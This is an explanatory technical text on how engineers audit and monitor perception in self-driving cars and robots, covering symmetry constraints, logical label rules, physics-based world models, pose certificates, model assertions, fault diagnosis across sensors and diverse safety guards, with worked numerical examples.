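A concept bottleneck requires a lot of labelling up front. Labelling ten concepts in each of 36,369 X-rays means 363,690 labels, or about 500 hours at five seconds each. Labelling can take much less time if each concept is labelled once per class instead of once per image. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept values, so 200 species and 112 concepts need only 22,400 values instead of 1.3 million. This doesn't work for pedestrians, whose legs may be visible in one image and hidden in the next.

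Language models can draft the labels, but people still have to review them. Chembu and colleagues used one to draft diagrams showing which objects influence a car's behaviour, and human reviewers had to change at least one link in 46% of the 3,189 diagrams.

This approach saves work later, when engineers analyze errors. Suppose the three-concept detector misses 100 pedestrians in a test. People label the three concepts in those images, which takes about 25 minutes at five seconds per label. Software then corrects one concept at a time and reruns *f*. If correcting "legs" repairs 70 of the misses and correcting "head" repairs another 20, the engineers know which concepts *g* needs to learn better, and people can focus on the remaining ten. Some of those will have several wrong concepts. Others will have all three correct, which suggests that *f* is faulty or that the list is missing a concept.

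This analysis is reliable only if each score measures the concept it is named after, so the auditor also has to test for leakage and check the concepts in cases the model got right. Once annotators have labelled a test sample, software can do most of the leakage test. The concept checks require new human labels whenever engineers retrain the model, because the new version may learn different shortcuts.

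With an end-to-end driving model, the same 100 misses would appear as cars that braked late or not at all. If the model also outputs an object list, the auditor can count how many of the pedestrians were on it. If a pedestrian was listed, the fault probably lies in how the model used the information, though it may not have used the list at all. Perception is the more likely cause when the pedestrian is missing from the list. The auditor couldn't confirm this by correcting the list and rerunning the model, because the path also depends on internal values that nobody can interpret.

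## Models constrained by geometry and physics

Some facts hold in every image, unlike concept labels, which differ from image to image. A parcel keeps its shape when it turns, a traffic light is never red and green at once, and a car can't jump sideways between consecutive frames. A designer can build such a fact into the model once, and it then applies even to inputs that nobody has labelled. The more wrong outputs the fact rules out, the more it helps an auditor.

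### Symmetry

Many laser scanners on car roofs scan all the way round. If the car turns on the spot, the scene stays the same and the perception component receives a rotated set of points. The positions it reports should then rotate by the same angle. Engineers call a network equivariant if it does this for every input. For a set of points *x*, a rotation *R* and a shift *t*, the condition is:

*f*(*Rx* + *t*) = *R* *f*(*x*) + *t*

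The designer builds rotation equivariance into the network's arithmetic, so rotating the input rotates the output by the same angle, whatever the weights are. The errors rotate too, so a network that places a pedestrian 40 centimetres from the true position will make the same 40-centimetre error after any rotation. An auditor who would otherwise test 36 headings, ten degrees apart, needs to test only one.

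The condition doesn't guarantee that any output is correct. In *Certifiable Object Pose Estimation*, Talak, Peng and Carlone (2022) tested how well EquiPose, a network based on this symmetry, finds an object's pose (its position and orientation) from a scan of the visible side. Only 16% of its poses for a car and 14% for a chair were within a tolerance of 5% of the object's size, while an ordinary network trained with labels got every pose within the tolerance. EquiPose had a harder job because it also has to handle cars and chairs of other shapes, and Talak and colleagues suspect that this makes it less accurate.

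Symmetry also saves less testing for a single object than for a whole scene. When a parcel turns in front of a fixed camera, one side disappears and another comes into view, so the new points aren't a rotated copy of the old ones.

Many networks are only roughly equivariant. To centre the object, engineers often subtract the average position of all the points before running the network and add it back afterwards. If 900 points are on a parcel and 100 stray points are on a shelf one metre behind it, the average moves 10 centimetres towards the shelf and the parcel ends up off-centre. In *A Correct-and-Certify Approach to Self-Supervise Object Pose Estimators via Ensemble Self-Training*, Shi, Talak and colleagues (2023) report that networks without exact equivariance make mistakes on such inputs. They instead compute a centre that discounts stray points.

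A designer can also choose the wrong symmetry. A network whose answer ignores rotation can't tell a sign pointing left from one pointing right.

### Logical rules on outputs

Rules can also restrict which labels may appear together. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, wrote 243 such rules for 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. Each box in the videos has labels from a set of 41, which describe the road user or traffic light, what it is doing and where it is. Most of the rules forbid a pair of labels, such as "red" and "green" for the same light. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which uses the same data, gives the example that a traffic light cannot turn left. Other rules allow several labels. For example, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist.

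With 41 labels, there are about 2.2 trillion possible combinations. The rules allow about 5 million of them, or one in 440,000.

Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six detectors on the videos without the rules. More than 90% of the detectors' predictions broke at least one rule, and all six detectors sometimes reported a light as both red and green. The 90% figure probably overstates how often labels contradicted each other, because many of the violations were probably missing labels. A box with no labels breaks exactly two rules, one requiring at least one type of object and the other requiring at least one location for anything except a traffic light. Most predictions broke about two rules, and the share of rule-breaking predictions rose to 99% at the highest confidence threshold, where the fewest labels remain.

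The researchers tried two ways of using the rules. The first adds a penalty during training for every broken rule. If a detector scores a light 0.8 for "red" and 0.7 for "green", one version of the penalty is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which reaches zero only if one of the scores does. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed by between −1.2 and +1.4 points, depending on the detector and the version of the penalty. The number of rule-breaking predictions never fell significantly.

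The other method corrects each prediction after the detector has made it. Software finds the smallest set of label changes that satisfies every rule, in about a millisecond. This guarantees that no output breaks a rule, so violations fell from over 90% to zero, but it lowered the accuracy of all six detectors by up to 0.4 points. Giunchiglia and colleagues then weighted the search against changing labels that a detector usually gets right. With these weights, accuracy never fell, but it rose by at most 0.18 points, even though they reported the best of nine thresholds for each detector.

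A repair removes a contradiction without establishing which label was right. Suppose the detector's reliability is 0.5 on red lights and 0.7 on green ones. In the example above, the penalty for deleting "red" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the penalty for deleting "green" is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the software deletes "red". If the light really is red, the car receives a dangerously wrong "green", and the contradiction that could have warned an engineer is gone. An auditor therefore needs the unrepaired outputs as well.

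Giunchiglia and colleagues call the effort of writing the rules negligible compared with annotating the videos. They kept only rules that every human label obeyed, so they had to drop the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some incorrect labels broke it. Rules can also help to find labelling mistakes.

A rule that holds in 22 videos may fail elsewhere. For example, none of the 41 labels is for an animal, so if a deer crosses the road, the detector can satisfy the rule about crossing only by labeling the deer a pedestrian or a cyclist, or by not reporting that it is crossing.

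### Physical meaning for internal variables

Some designers give a network's internal numbers a physical meaning and make them follow an equation of motion. Ivan Ruchkin's group at the University of Florida does this with world models, networks that predict what a machine's sensors will record next, given its actions. An ordinary world model stores the scene in numbers that people can't interpret. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2024) describes a world model in which some of the numbers stand for quantities such as position, angle and speed.

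The designer has to supply camera images, a record of the machine's actions, rough measurements of its state, and the form of the equations. The model learns any unknown constants in the equations, such as mass or friction. One network estimates the physical quantities from each image. The equations then predict the next state from two successive estimates and the latest action.

For a car braking towards a pedestrian, the equation could be:

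next distance = 2 × current distance − previous distance + braking × (time step)²

Suppose the distance was 30.0 metres one time step ago and is now 28.6 metres. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the time step is 0.1 seconds, the next distance is 2 × 28.6 − 30.0 + 8 × 0.1² = 27.28 metres. An engineer can compare this prediction with the next image, and a safety monitor can check whether the predicted path enters an occupied lane.

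The equation guarantees that every prediction follows from the two estimates before it, but not that those estimates are right. If the network puts the pedestrian 10 metres too far away in both images, the predicted approach will be physically consistent but in the wrong place.

Mao and colleagues tested their model on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and on Donkey Car, a small self-driving racing car. The model predicted 30 steps ahead with lower error than networks that learned the motion from data alone. In the simulated tasks, where the true constants are known, the model also estimated them with small errors.

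The rough measurements were the true state plus artificial errors, which were equally likely to go in either direction. Such errors largely cancel out across the 60,000 recorded runs per task. But a network trained on data from a real positioning sensor that always reads two metres too far north would learn the same error.

Mao and colleagues also warn that predictions will get worse if the equations leave out an important effect, such as tyre slip or air resistance, although the learned constants may partly compensate. This compensation can hide the omission from an auditor. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second during training and air resistance slows it by 0.1 metres per second squared. If the equation has no term for air resistance, the model will add this to its friction constant, which then no longer measures friction alone. At 30 metres per second, air resistance is nine times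 as strong, so the prediction is off by 0.8 metres per second squared.

A University of Florida profile of Ruchkin lists better performance across tasks and environments among the advantages of his world models. Mao and colleagues call this an open question that they have not yet tested systematically.

### Certificates for object pose

Rules and equations exclude only impossible outputs, so an output that satisfies them can still be wrong. To establish that an output is correct, an auditor needs a certificate, a label-free test, computed from the input and output, that guarantees correctness under stated assumptions. Talak and colleagues developed one for object pose.

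Their system, C-3PO, starts with a set of points on the visible surface of an object, such as a mug, measured by a depth camera. It also has a digital model of the mug's shape, on which someone has marked a few keypoints, for instance one on the handle. The system works in three steps:

1. A neural network proposes where each keypoint is, including hidden ones. Software then finds the pose that best matches the keypoints on the digital model to the proposed ones.
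2. A corrector moves the proposed keypoints until the digital model, in the resulting pose, lies as close as possible to the observed points. It averages the squared distance from each observed point to the nearest point on the model. It doesn't measure distances in the other direction, because the back of the mug is hidden and has no observed points.
3. Two tests decide whether to certify the result.

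The fit test requires every observed point to lie within a small distance of the posed model. A pose that puts a visible handle in the wrong place therefore fails, even if the average distance is small. The visibility test checks whether the visible part of the object is enough to determine the pose. If a mug's handle is hidden, many orientations would fit, so the test requires an observed point near the predicted handle.

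The true pose belongs to the set of poses that could have produced the observed points. The fit test shows that the estimated pose belongs to this set too, and the visibility test shows that no two poses in the set differ by more than a centimetre. The estimate is therefore within a centimetre of the truth, regardless of how the network arrived at its keypoints.

The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

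- Every observed point lies on the object, apart from a measurement error below a known limit.
- The object has exactly the shape of the digital model, and the software represents that shape by sufficiently dense points.
- The keypoints in the visibility test really do determine the pose when they are visible.

For a sugar box, Talak and colleagues set the tolerance at 1 centimetre in the fit test and 1.5 centimetres in the visibility test. If the camera's error never exceeds 2 millimetres (an invented figure), a certified pose puts every part of the box's surface within 1.2 centimetres of where it should be. The chosen keypoints must also determine the pose even if each is up to about 2.9 centimetres from the visible surface. That distance is the sum of the two tolerances and twice the camera's error.

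Talak and colleagues did not prove the last assumption for any object, because doing so is hard. They picked the keypoints by hand. For a box, they chose sets that require at least three visible sides. For most other objects, they assumed that any view was sufficient and let the visibility test pass automatically. Their experiments therefore show how well the certificate works in practice, but the proof's guarantee does not fully apply to them.

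### Training on certified outputs

Networks trained on simulated scans often fail on real ones, and the usual remedy is to have people label real scans. Talak and colleagues used the fit test instead. They ran the simulation-trained network on unlabelled scans, corrected its keypoints and kept only the outputs that passed. They then trained the network on these outputs, collected more that passed, and trained it again.

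The table shows the share of poses within 2 centimetres of the truth, averaged over the object's surface, on scans of real household objects.

| Object | Trained in simulation | With the corrector | After self-training | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustard bottle | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Chips can | 0% | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| Banana | 2% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Extra large clamp | 0% | 54% | 100% | 98% |
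| Cracker box | 0% | 38% | 68% | 98% |

For the first four objects, the fit test replaced the labels almost completely. It worked even when the unlabelled scans contained a mixture of objects. A network trained on chairs never passed the test when it received a table, bottle, laptop or skateboard, so it learned only from the chairs.

The fit test can accept wrong poses when only one face of a box is visible, because many poses then fit equally well. After self-training, 98% of the outputs for the cracker box passed the test, but only 69% of those were correct. Self-training uses the fit test alone, so the network learned from its own wrong poses that passed. The network trained with labels reached 98%, probably because it learned how the box usually stands in these scenes, so it could fail in another kitchen.

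Adding the visibility test removes these errors, but at a price:

| Object | All outputs correct | Correct if they pass the fit test | Correct if they pass both tests | Share passing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pudding box | 50% | 26% | 100% | 8% |
| Wood block | 62% | 48% | 100% | 22% |
| Cracker box | 68% | 69% | 100% | 42% |
| Mug (simulated) | 68% | 83% | 100% | 22% |

Pudding-box outputs that passed the fit test were less likely to be correct than outputs in general. Every output that passed both tests was correct, but the samples were small. For the mug, 11 of the 50 test scans (22%) produced outputs that passed both tests, so the true error rate among such outputs could still be as high as 24%.

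The tests also reject many correct outputs, so a failed test is weak evidence of an error. Talak and colleagues write that the share of outputs passing the fit test came close to 100% in many cases. Of their 16 simulated objects, six ended with 98% or more passing, but five ended with 28% or less. For the chair, every pose was correct but only 12% passed.

A single stray point can also make a correct pose fail. To isolate an object, software first outlines it in the camera image, and a slightly wrong outline adds points from the table or wall behind it. Shi and colleagues found stray points even with outlines drawn by people. They limited the influence of any single point and added a check that the posed model's outline matches the outline in the image. They also trained several networks together, so each could learn from the others' passing outputs. The share of passing outputs rose from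 19% to 80% over 3,000 rounds of training. On selected objects, accuracy was about 10% higher on average than with CosyPose, a network trained with labels. These checks test whether a pose fits, but they don't include a visibility test, so an ambiguous view could still produce a wrong pose that passes.

### A reflection that passes every test

Suppose a road bends to the left in front of a glass shopfront, and the glass reflects a pedestrian on the pavement. Some laser pulses bounce off the glass, hit the pedestrian and return the same way. The scanner calculates positions as if light travelled in straight lines, so it places the points behind the glass, straight ahead of the car. The component draws a box of the right height and width around them.

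The box around the pedestrian's reflection satisfies every constraint in this section, even though nobody is standing there and the car may brake unnecessarily. The box rotates correctly if the car turns, "pedestrian" and "pavement" are an allowed pair of labels, and the reflection moves smoothly at walking speed, as the equation of motion requires. The box could even pass a certificate check that uses a precise model of this person's body, since people are nearly symmetrical and their mirror images fit almost as well.

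The certificate's proof is still valid, but its first assumption has failed because the observed points don't lie on an object at that position. Neither test can detect this failure.

A certificate of this kind also requires a reference shape. Manufacturers make mustard bottles, traffic cones and hip implants from design drawings that can provide one. Smoke and fragments of a burst tyre have no standard shape, and a tumour can have almost any outline. An engineer could describe a typical tumour and allow large deviations, but a tolerance wide enough for every real tumour would probably also accept many harmless shadows. Pedestrians are an intermediate case, because human bodies have a common structure but their outlines change with movement, clothing and luggage.

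### The checks that people still have to make

The tests save the most work when someone would otherwise have to check every output, for instance because a robot will act on it or a network will train on it. Suppose a warehouse robot estimates 10,000 poses. If 98% pass both tests, as with a simulated table in Talak and colleagues' experiments, people have to check the 200 that failed. They should also check a random sample of about 300 that passed, which is the number the rule of three requires for a 1% limit. That makes 500 checks instead of 10,000. If only 42% pass, as with the cracker box, the total is 6,100.

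Before any of this, someone has to obtain the digital model, mark the keypoints and decide which of them determine the pose. Talak and colleagues marked keypoints on 19 household objects by hand. Setting the tolerance of the fit test can also require human judgment. Talak and colleagues suggest looking at a set of results and choosing a value that passes the visibly correct poses and fails the others. Later, someone has to notice if the manufacturer changes the bottle or if the camera's errors exceed the assumed limit.

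To check the rules, an auditor has to read 243 short sentences and look for exceptions. Checking a physical model requires identifying which forces its equations omit and comparing its internal position and speed with measurements from a better sensor on a random sample of inputs.

When a constraint or test fails, the error is easy to describe. The log might show that the system labelled a light both red and green in frame 212, or that a car's estimated position jumped four metres in a tenth of a second. If an estimated pose fails, the auditor can overlay the object's digital model on the observed points and see, for example, that 30 points on the handle lie outside it. Unlike a heat map, this display shows what is wrong and by how many centimetres.

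A wrong output that passes every test looks the same to an auditor as a correct one. For example, the scanner's record of a reflection in a shopfront could show a well-shaped box around a cluster of points, moving at 5 km/h. A camera beside the scanner would not expose the error, because it would record the reflection in the same place. A map would show a shop there, which conflicts with the detection. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) develops ways to trace such disagreements between sources to the faulty one.

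## Checking outputs against one another across time, sensors and modules

If a car appears in the first and third frames of a video, it should also appear in the second, unless something hides it. A detector that reports the car, then nothing, then the car again has almost certainly made a mistake, and we can tell without labeling the video. Unlike the certificates for object pose, these consistency checks don't require a digital model of the object, so they also work for pedestrians and other things without a fixed shape. But a disagreement doesn't show which output is wrong. In the video, the detector probably missed the car once, but the two detections could also be false alarms.

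### Model assertions

In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) turn such rules into short programs. A model assertion takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where zero means it found no problem. One assertion looks for objects that flicker in and out of a video. Another projects the lidar model's three-dimensional boxes onto the camera image and checks whether they match the camera model's boxes. It came out of conversations with a self-driving company whose engineers had noticed that the two models sometimes disagreed. A medical assertion flags heart-monitor diagnoses of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) that switch rapidly on and off, because European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal for that diagnosis.

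People can audit these programs by reading them. For example, the paper's sample code for the sensor check loops over the lidar boxes and counts those that overlap no camera box. It never loops over the camera boxes, so it doesn't flag a pedestrian that only the camera detects. A reviewer can notice this within a minute and add the missing loop.

Kang and colleagues tested assertions on television news, driving, traffic video and heart recordings. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code, and between 88% and 100% of the outputs flagged contained real errors. Someone who inspects 100 flagged outputs will therefore find at least about 88 errors, whereas 100 random outputs from a detector that errs 1% of the time would contain about one. The model was highly confident in many of the flagged errors, so a method that sends people only the uncertain cases would have missed them.

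These percentages cover only the alarms. If the detector misses the car in all three frames, its outputs are consistent, so the assertion returns zero.

Assertions can also reduce the labelling needed for training. Software can fill in the car's missing box from the frames on either side and use it as a training label, although this would add a third false box if the two neighbouring boxes were false. Training on these labels improved models by up to 46% in relative terms without any new human labels. When people did label flagged images, choosing them by assertion scores cut labelling costs by up to 40% compared with choosing the most uncertain ones. The selection method favours assertions whose alarms have recently become less frequent, on the theory that more labels of the same kind will help further. However, fewer alarms don't prove that the detector has improved, because it could also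 stop flickering by missing the car in every frame.

### Ranking the most suspicious tracks

Someone has to think of each assertion in advance. The severity scores of different assertions also aren't comparable, so an auditor with 500 alarms and time to check 50 can't tell which to check first. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) address this in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* with Fixy, a system that learns its scores from existing labels. They developed it at a self-driving research centre that pays outside companies to label its recordings. The centre's own experts audit those labels but can't check all of them.

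Fixy joins overlapping boxes from human labellers and detectors into bundles, and joins bundles from successive moments into a track, the record of one object over time. The user names measurable features, such as a box's volume or speed, and Fixy learns from past labels how common each value is. In simplified form, a track's score is:

score = average over features of −ln(likelihood of the feature's value)

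Suppose a track has an ordinary volume, with a likelihood of 0.8, and an ordinary speed of 30 mph, with a likelihood of 0.9 (all likelihoods here are invented). Its score is about 0.16. If its speed were 300 mph instead, with a likelihood of 0.001, its score would be about 3.6.

An auditor looking for objects that a detector made up starts with the least plausible tracks, but one looking for objects that labellers overlooked starts with the most plausible tracks that have no human label. A detection that looks entirely normal for several seconds is probably real. In a public data set from the ride-hailing company Lyft, for example, the labellers missed a black truck within 25 metres of the recording car, although a detector had followed it steadily.

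Such omissions are common. Stanford DAWN's *Finding Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports that more than 70% of the validation scenes in a public driving data set lack at least one box, even though a leading company labelled them. Fixy found 18 of 24 errors in one scene from the Toyota Research Institute, according to Wevolver's *Did you check for potential errors in the labeled training dataset*. Kang and colleagues report that Fixy finds label errors with up to twice the precision of hand-written assertions. If 20 of 100 tracks chosen by such assertions contained real errors, up to 40 of 100 chosen by Fixy would. Talk slides from Databricks (2022) report a similar result for model errors. After the researchers removed every error that the older assertions could find, Fixy was still about twice as precise as picking the outputs on which the model was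 least certain.

The search for overlooked objects works less well for rare ones. If few past labels are of wheelchair users, their shape and speed will seem unlikely, and an unlabelled wheelchair user will end up far down the list. A detector also has to find the object, because if both the labeller and the detector missed the truck, there would be no track to rank.

### Rules that cover several frames

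Engineers can state rules about time precisely in a temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "in the next five frames". One such language, Timed Quality Temporal Logic, also handles confidence scores. Antonante and colleagues quote this example:

at every time step, for every object: if P(cyclist) > 0.7, then P(cyclist) > 0.6 for the same object in each of the next 5 frames

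Scores of 0.75, 0.72, 0.66 and 0.58 break the rule at the fourth frame. A cyclist whose score stays at 0.65 never triggers it, and neither does a postbox that scores 0.9 as a cyclist in every frame. The rule also depends on software that tracks each object from frame to frame. If that software treats the cyclist as a new object after each flicker, there may be nothing to compare.

Changes of class played a part in the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. She was walking a bicycle across the road when an Uber test car hit her. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, reproduce the car's classifications from the federal investigation:

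| Seconds before impact | Class | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | radar |
| 5.2 | other | lidar |
| 4.2 | vehicle | lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | lidar |
| 2.6 | bicycle | lidar |
| 1.5 | unknown | lidar |
| 1.2 | bicycle | lidar |

Each time the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore never predicted that the woman would cross the road, although the car's sensors had detected her for more than five seconds. A check that flagged changes of class would have raised an alarm at least 4.2 seconds before the impact. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared can stop from 70 km/h in about 2.4 seconds. But a car that braked hard at every change of class might brake constantly, because distant objects are hard to classify. Engineers would have to decide which changes matter,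 or keep the object's history when its class changes.

### Finding the faulty module

If the lidar reports an obstacle and the camera doesn't, at least one of them is wrong. Further comparisons can help identify which. Antonante and colleagues treat each comparison as a test and use a diagnostic graph to link it to the possible faults it checks for. Software then looks for the faults that best explain the list of passed and failed tests, called a syndrome.

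Suppose a car has a lidar detector, a camera detector and a fusion module that combines their results. One test compares lidar with camera, and another compares camera with fusion. If at most one module is faulty and the tests are reliable, every syndrome has a single explanation:

| Lidar against camera | Camera against fusion | Faulty module |
|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | none |
| fail | pass | lidar |
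| pass | fail | fusion |
| fail | fail | camera |

This no longer works when two modules are faulty. If both tests fail, the camera alone may be faulty, but any two of the modules or all three could also be faulty. The results can also point to the wrong module. Suppose the lidar and the camera both stop detecting a pedestrian whom the fusion module has kept from an earlier frame. The lidar and camera agree, while the camera and fusion module disagree, so according to the table the fusion module is faulty, even though it is the only one of the three that still has the pedestrian.

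A system is *t*-diagnosable if its test results always identify every fault, provided there are no more than *t*. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, take this definition from research on computers whose processors test one another. If faulty processors can give arbitrary test results, a system of *n* processors can be *t*-diagnosable only if:

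*n* ≥ 2*t* + 1

With three processors, two faulty ones could agree with each other and make the healthy one look faulty, so *t* is at most 1. With five, *t* can be 2, but only if at least two others test each processor. If the five form a ring and each tests only the next one, two faults can produce the same test results as a different pair of faults, so *t* is still 1.

Real tests sometimes miss faults and raise false alarms. Antonante and colleagues therefore also use a probabilistic version, in which a test detects fault *i* with probability *dᵢ* and raises a false alarm about it with probability *aᵢ*:

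P(test passes) = product of (1 − *dᵢ*) over the faults present × product of (1 − *aᵢ*) over the faults absent

If *d* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.05 for both detectors, a comparison passes with probability 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5%, when only the camera is wrong. When both are wrong, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, which is reasonable if their errors are unrelated. But in the most dangerous case, when both miss the same pedestrian, their outputs match and the comparison passes, so the 1% estimate is far too low.

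### A test on a simulated car

Antonante and colleagues tested fault identification in simulation on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They monitored its lidar, camera, radar and fusion modules. Each module's output could contain a missing or nonexistent obstacle, a position error of more than 2.5 metres, or a wrong class. They checked for these faults with eighteen tests, three for each pair of modules. The ten scenarios included an overturned truck, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle and two turkeys on the road.

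The probabilistic method was right in 93.3% of its verdicts on whether a particular fault was present. A much simpler rule, which always blames the less reliable of the two modules according to a fixed ranking, was right in 92.4%. The test set had 165 snapshots with 16 possible faults each, or 2,640 verdicts, so the difference is 24 verdicts. The simple rule was more accurate on which module was faulty, at 85.6% against 83.0%.

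High accuracy is easier to reach because most possible faults are absent at any given moment. The probabilistic method missed about a third of the faults that were present (67% recall). It was also worse at recognising whether anything was wrong (77%) than a rule that raises an alarm whenever any test fails (89%). A car that only needs to know when to slow down could therefore use the simplest rule. The probabilistic method is mainly useful to engineers who want to know what to repair.

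The number of faults that the tests are guaranteed to identify depends on how reliable the tests are:

| If a fault is present, the test | Faults always identifiable |
|---|---|
| always fails | up to 5 |
| may pass only if everything it compares is faulty | up to 3 |
| may always pass | 0 |

An auditor who wants to rely on the guarantee therefore has to establish how the tests behave, which takes known faults and ground truth.

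In a separate scenario, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it but the camera didn't, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. At 8.4 metres per second, the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but the lidar missed it too. For a few metres, the lidar and the camera both showed an empty road, so all the relevant tests passed and the alarm stopped. It resumed when the radar detected the deer again. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the first alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, with no false alarms. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test would take into account that a deer is unlikely to vanish when it leaves the radar's view.

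### Predicting what the sensors should report

Jha and colleagues propose building this kind of expectation into the whole system. Perception software usually infers what is in the world from sensor data. In their design, the car instead keeps a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict what each sensor will report next. If the difference between prediction and report (the prediction error) is small, the car slightly adjusts its model. A large error is a "surprise" that needs an explanation.

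They compare this to a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking positions:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

*K* = variance of prediction ÷ (variance of prediction + variance of measurement)

Suppose the car predicts that a pedestrian will be 27.3 metres away, with a typical error of 0.3 metres, and the camera's typical error is 0.6 metres. *K* is then 0.09 ÷ 0.45, or 0.2. If the camera reports 27.8 metres, the new estimate is 27.4. The 0.5-metre difference between the report and the prediction is normal, since the expected spread is √0.45, or about 0.67 metres. A report of 31.3 metres would be surprising, because it differs from the prediction by about six times the expected spread.

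Jha and colleagues want to extend this from positions to the types and intentions of objects. If someone ahead could be a cyclist or a pedestrian, the car can keep both possibilities and check which better predicts the next frames, since cyclists usually move with the traffic and pedestrians across it. Prediction can also expose an object that the detector doesn't recognise. If an overturned truck hides several cars, their sudden disappearance contradicts the prediction even though the truck is missing from the model.

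The system can respond to a surprise by changing how it uses its sensors, revising its model or moving the vehicle. It might ignore one unreliable sensor for a few frames, rebuild the model if readings from many sensors contradict it, or move into the shade of a lorry if the sun is dazzling the camera. In one example, the model predicts a van on a motorway, but the camera detects a bicycle, which is a picture painted on the van's rear doors. A slower reasoning layer applies the rule that bicycles aren't allowed on motorways and keeps the model's prediction of a van.

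This caution can be dangerous if the surprising report is correct. Someone might be cycling illegally on the motorway or have stepped into the road. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 70 km/h covers almost 6 metres while it ignores a sensor for three frames. Jha and colleagues present a concept without mathematics or a case study, so they don't measure how often such delays would matter.

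They also acknowledge that a system can be consistently wrong. If the detector misses all red cars, the car's model of its surroundings will contain none and predict none, and the sensor output will match that prediction until the car hits one. They propose looking for such faults before release by driving a few million simulated miles and comparing the car's model with the simulated world. This can reveal that the detector misses red cars, because their positions in the simulation are known, but only if the simulation includes red cars.

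### When two sensors fail together

Comparing sensors helps only when at least one of them is right. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian in 1 of 10,000 encounters (0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose half of each sensor's misses happen in smoke, which blinds both of them in 0.5% of encounters. Both then miss the same pedestrian in at least 1 of 200 encounters, fifty times as often, even though each sensor still misses only 1% on its own. Adding another sensor that smoke also blinds would hardly help.

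For two sensors with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation of *r* between their misses, the joint miss rate is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Correlation *r* | Joint miss rate at *p* = 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 200 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a test, doubles the joint miss rate.

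A fairly small test can reveal a strong common cause. In 10,000 encounters, independent sensors would jointly miss about one pedestrian, whereas the smoke would cause about 50 joint misses. But if the engineers recorded all 10,000 encounters in clear air, they would probably see no joint misses and might conclude that the sensors were independent.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend using diverse components but warn against assuming that they fail independently. They advise estimating the correlation between failures from experimental data where possible. Sensors that work on different physical principles are the most likely to have weakly correlated failures. Two networks that process the same camera image are much more likely to make the same mistake, particularly if they were trained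 on similar data.

### Guards built in a different way

The same problem affects a guard, a component that checks what the main system is about to do and can override it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that designers should put as little trust as possible in learned components and surround them with simpler ones that people can fully understand. This works well for a drone that must stay inside a permitted area, because a conventional navigation system can check the drone's position and turn it back at the boundary, whatever the learned software does.

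A car's guard needs the positions of other people, which usually requires learned perception. If it uses the main system's model of the world, it will miss any pedestrian missing from that model. A guard with its own learned perception may catch the error, but when the two models disagree, it isn't clear which to trust. A guard without machine learning is easier to verify, but it represents its surroundings only crudely, so it may brake late or without reason. It can even make the car less safe. Jha and colleagues describe a car that moves over to give a cyclist more room, and a simple lane-keeping guard that steers it back towards the cyclist.

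The case for diverse guards often relies on multiplying failure rates, which Bloomfield and Rushby call naive. By this argument, if the main system and the guard each fail in 1 of 10,000 demands, they should both fail in only 1 of 100 million. Confirming that rate directly would take about 300 million demands without a joint failure, by the rule of three, and there is no good reason to assume independence without a test. Some situations are hard for any system to interpret, and they don't become noticeably rarer as engineers deal with more of them. In one San Francisco accident, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged the person several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set would have included this situation.

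They still think diversity is useful, because it can reduce how often the final safety system has to act. Nuclear power stations have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a separate shutdown system that provides the guarantee. In a car designed along these lines, diverse learned perception systems would feed one model of the world, a guard would check planned actions against that model, and a conventionally engineered emergency system would be the backup. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency system would detect an unknown obstacle and brake hard at the last moment. A diverse guard could have changed lanes earlier, so harsh braking would be rare.

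The guarantee then depends entirely on the emergency system. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the American Automobile Association found that current automatic braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Bloomfield and Rushby propose several backups, each for narrow conditions, such as radar and braking for dense traffic, and cameras with conventional image processing for motorways. Another component would detect which conditions apply, and it would also need strong evidence that it works. Recognising pedestrians without machine learning is also difficult, and even SMIRK uses a neural network for this.

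### What people still have to inspect

Suppose a fleet's log contains 100,000 tracks, and consistency checks flag 600 of them. If 90% of the flags are right, a person who inspects the flagged tracks finds 540 errors. Because errors are rare, a person choosing tracks at random would have to inspect tens of thousands or more to find as many.

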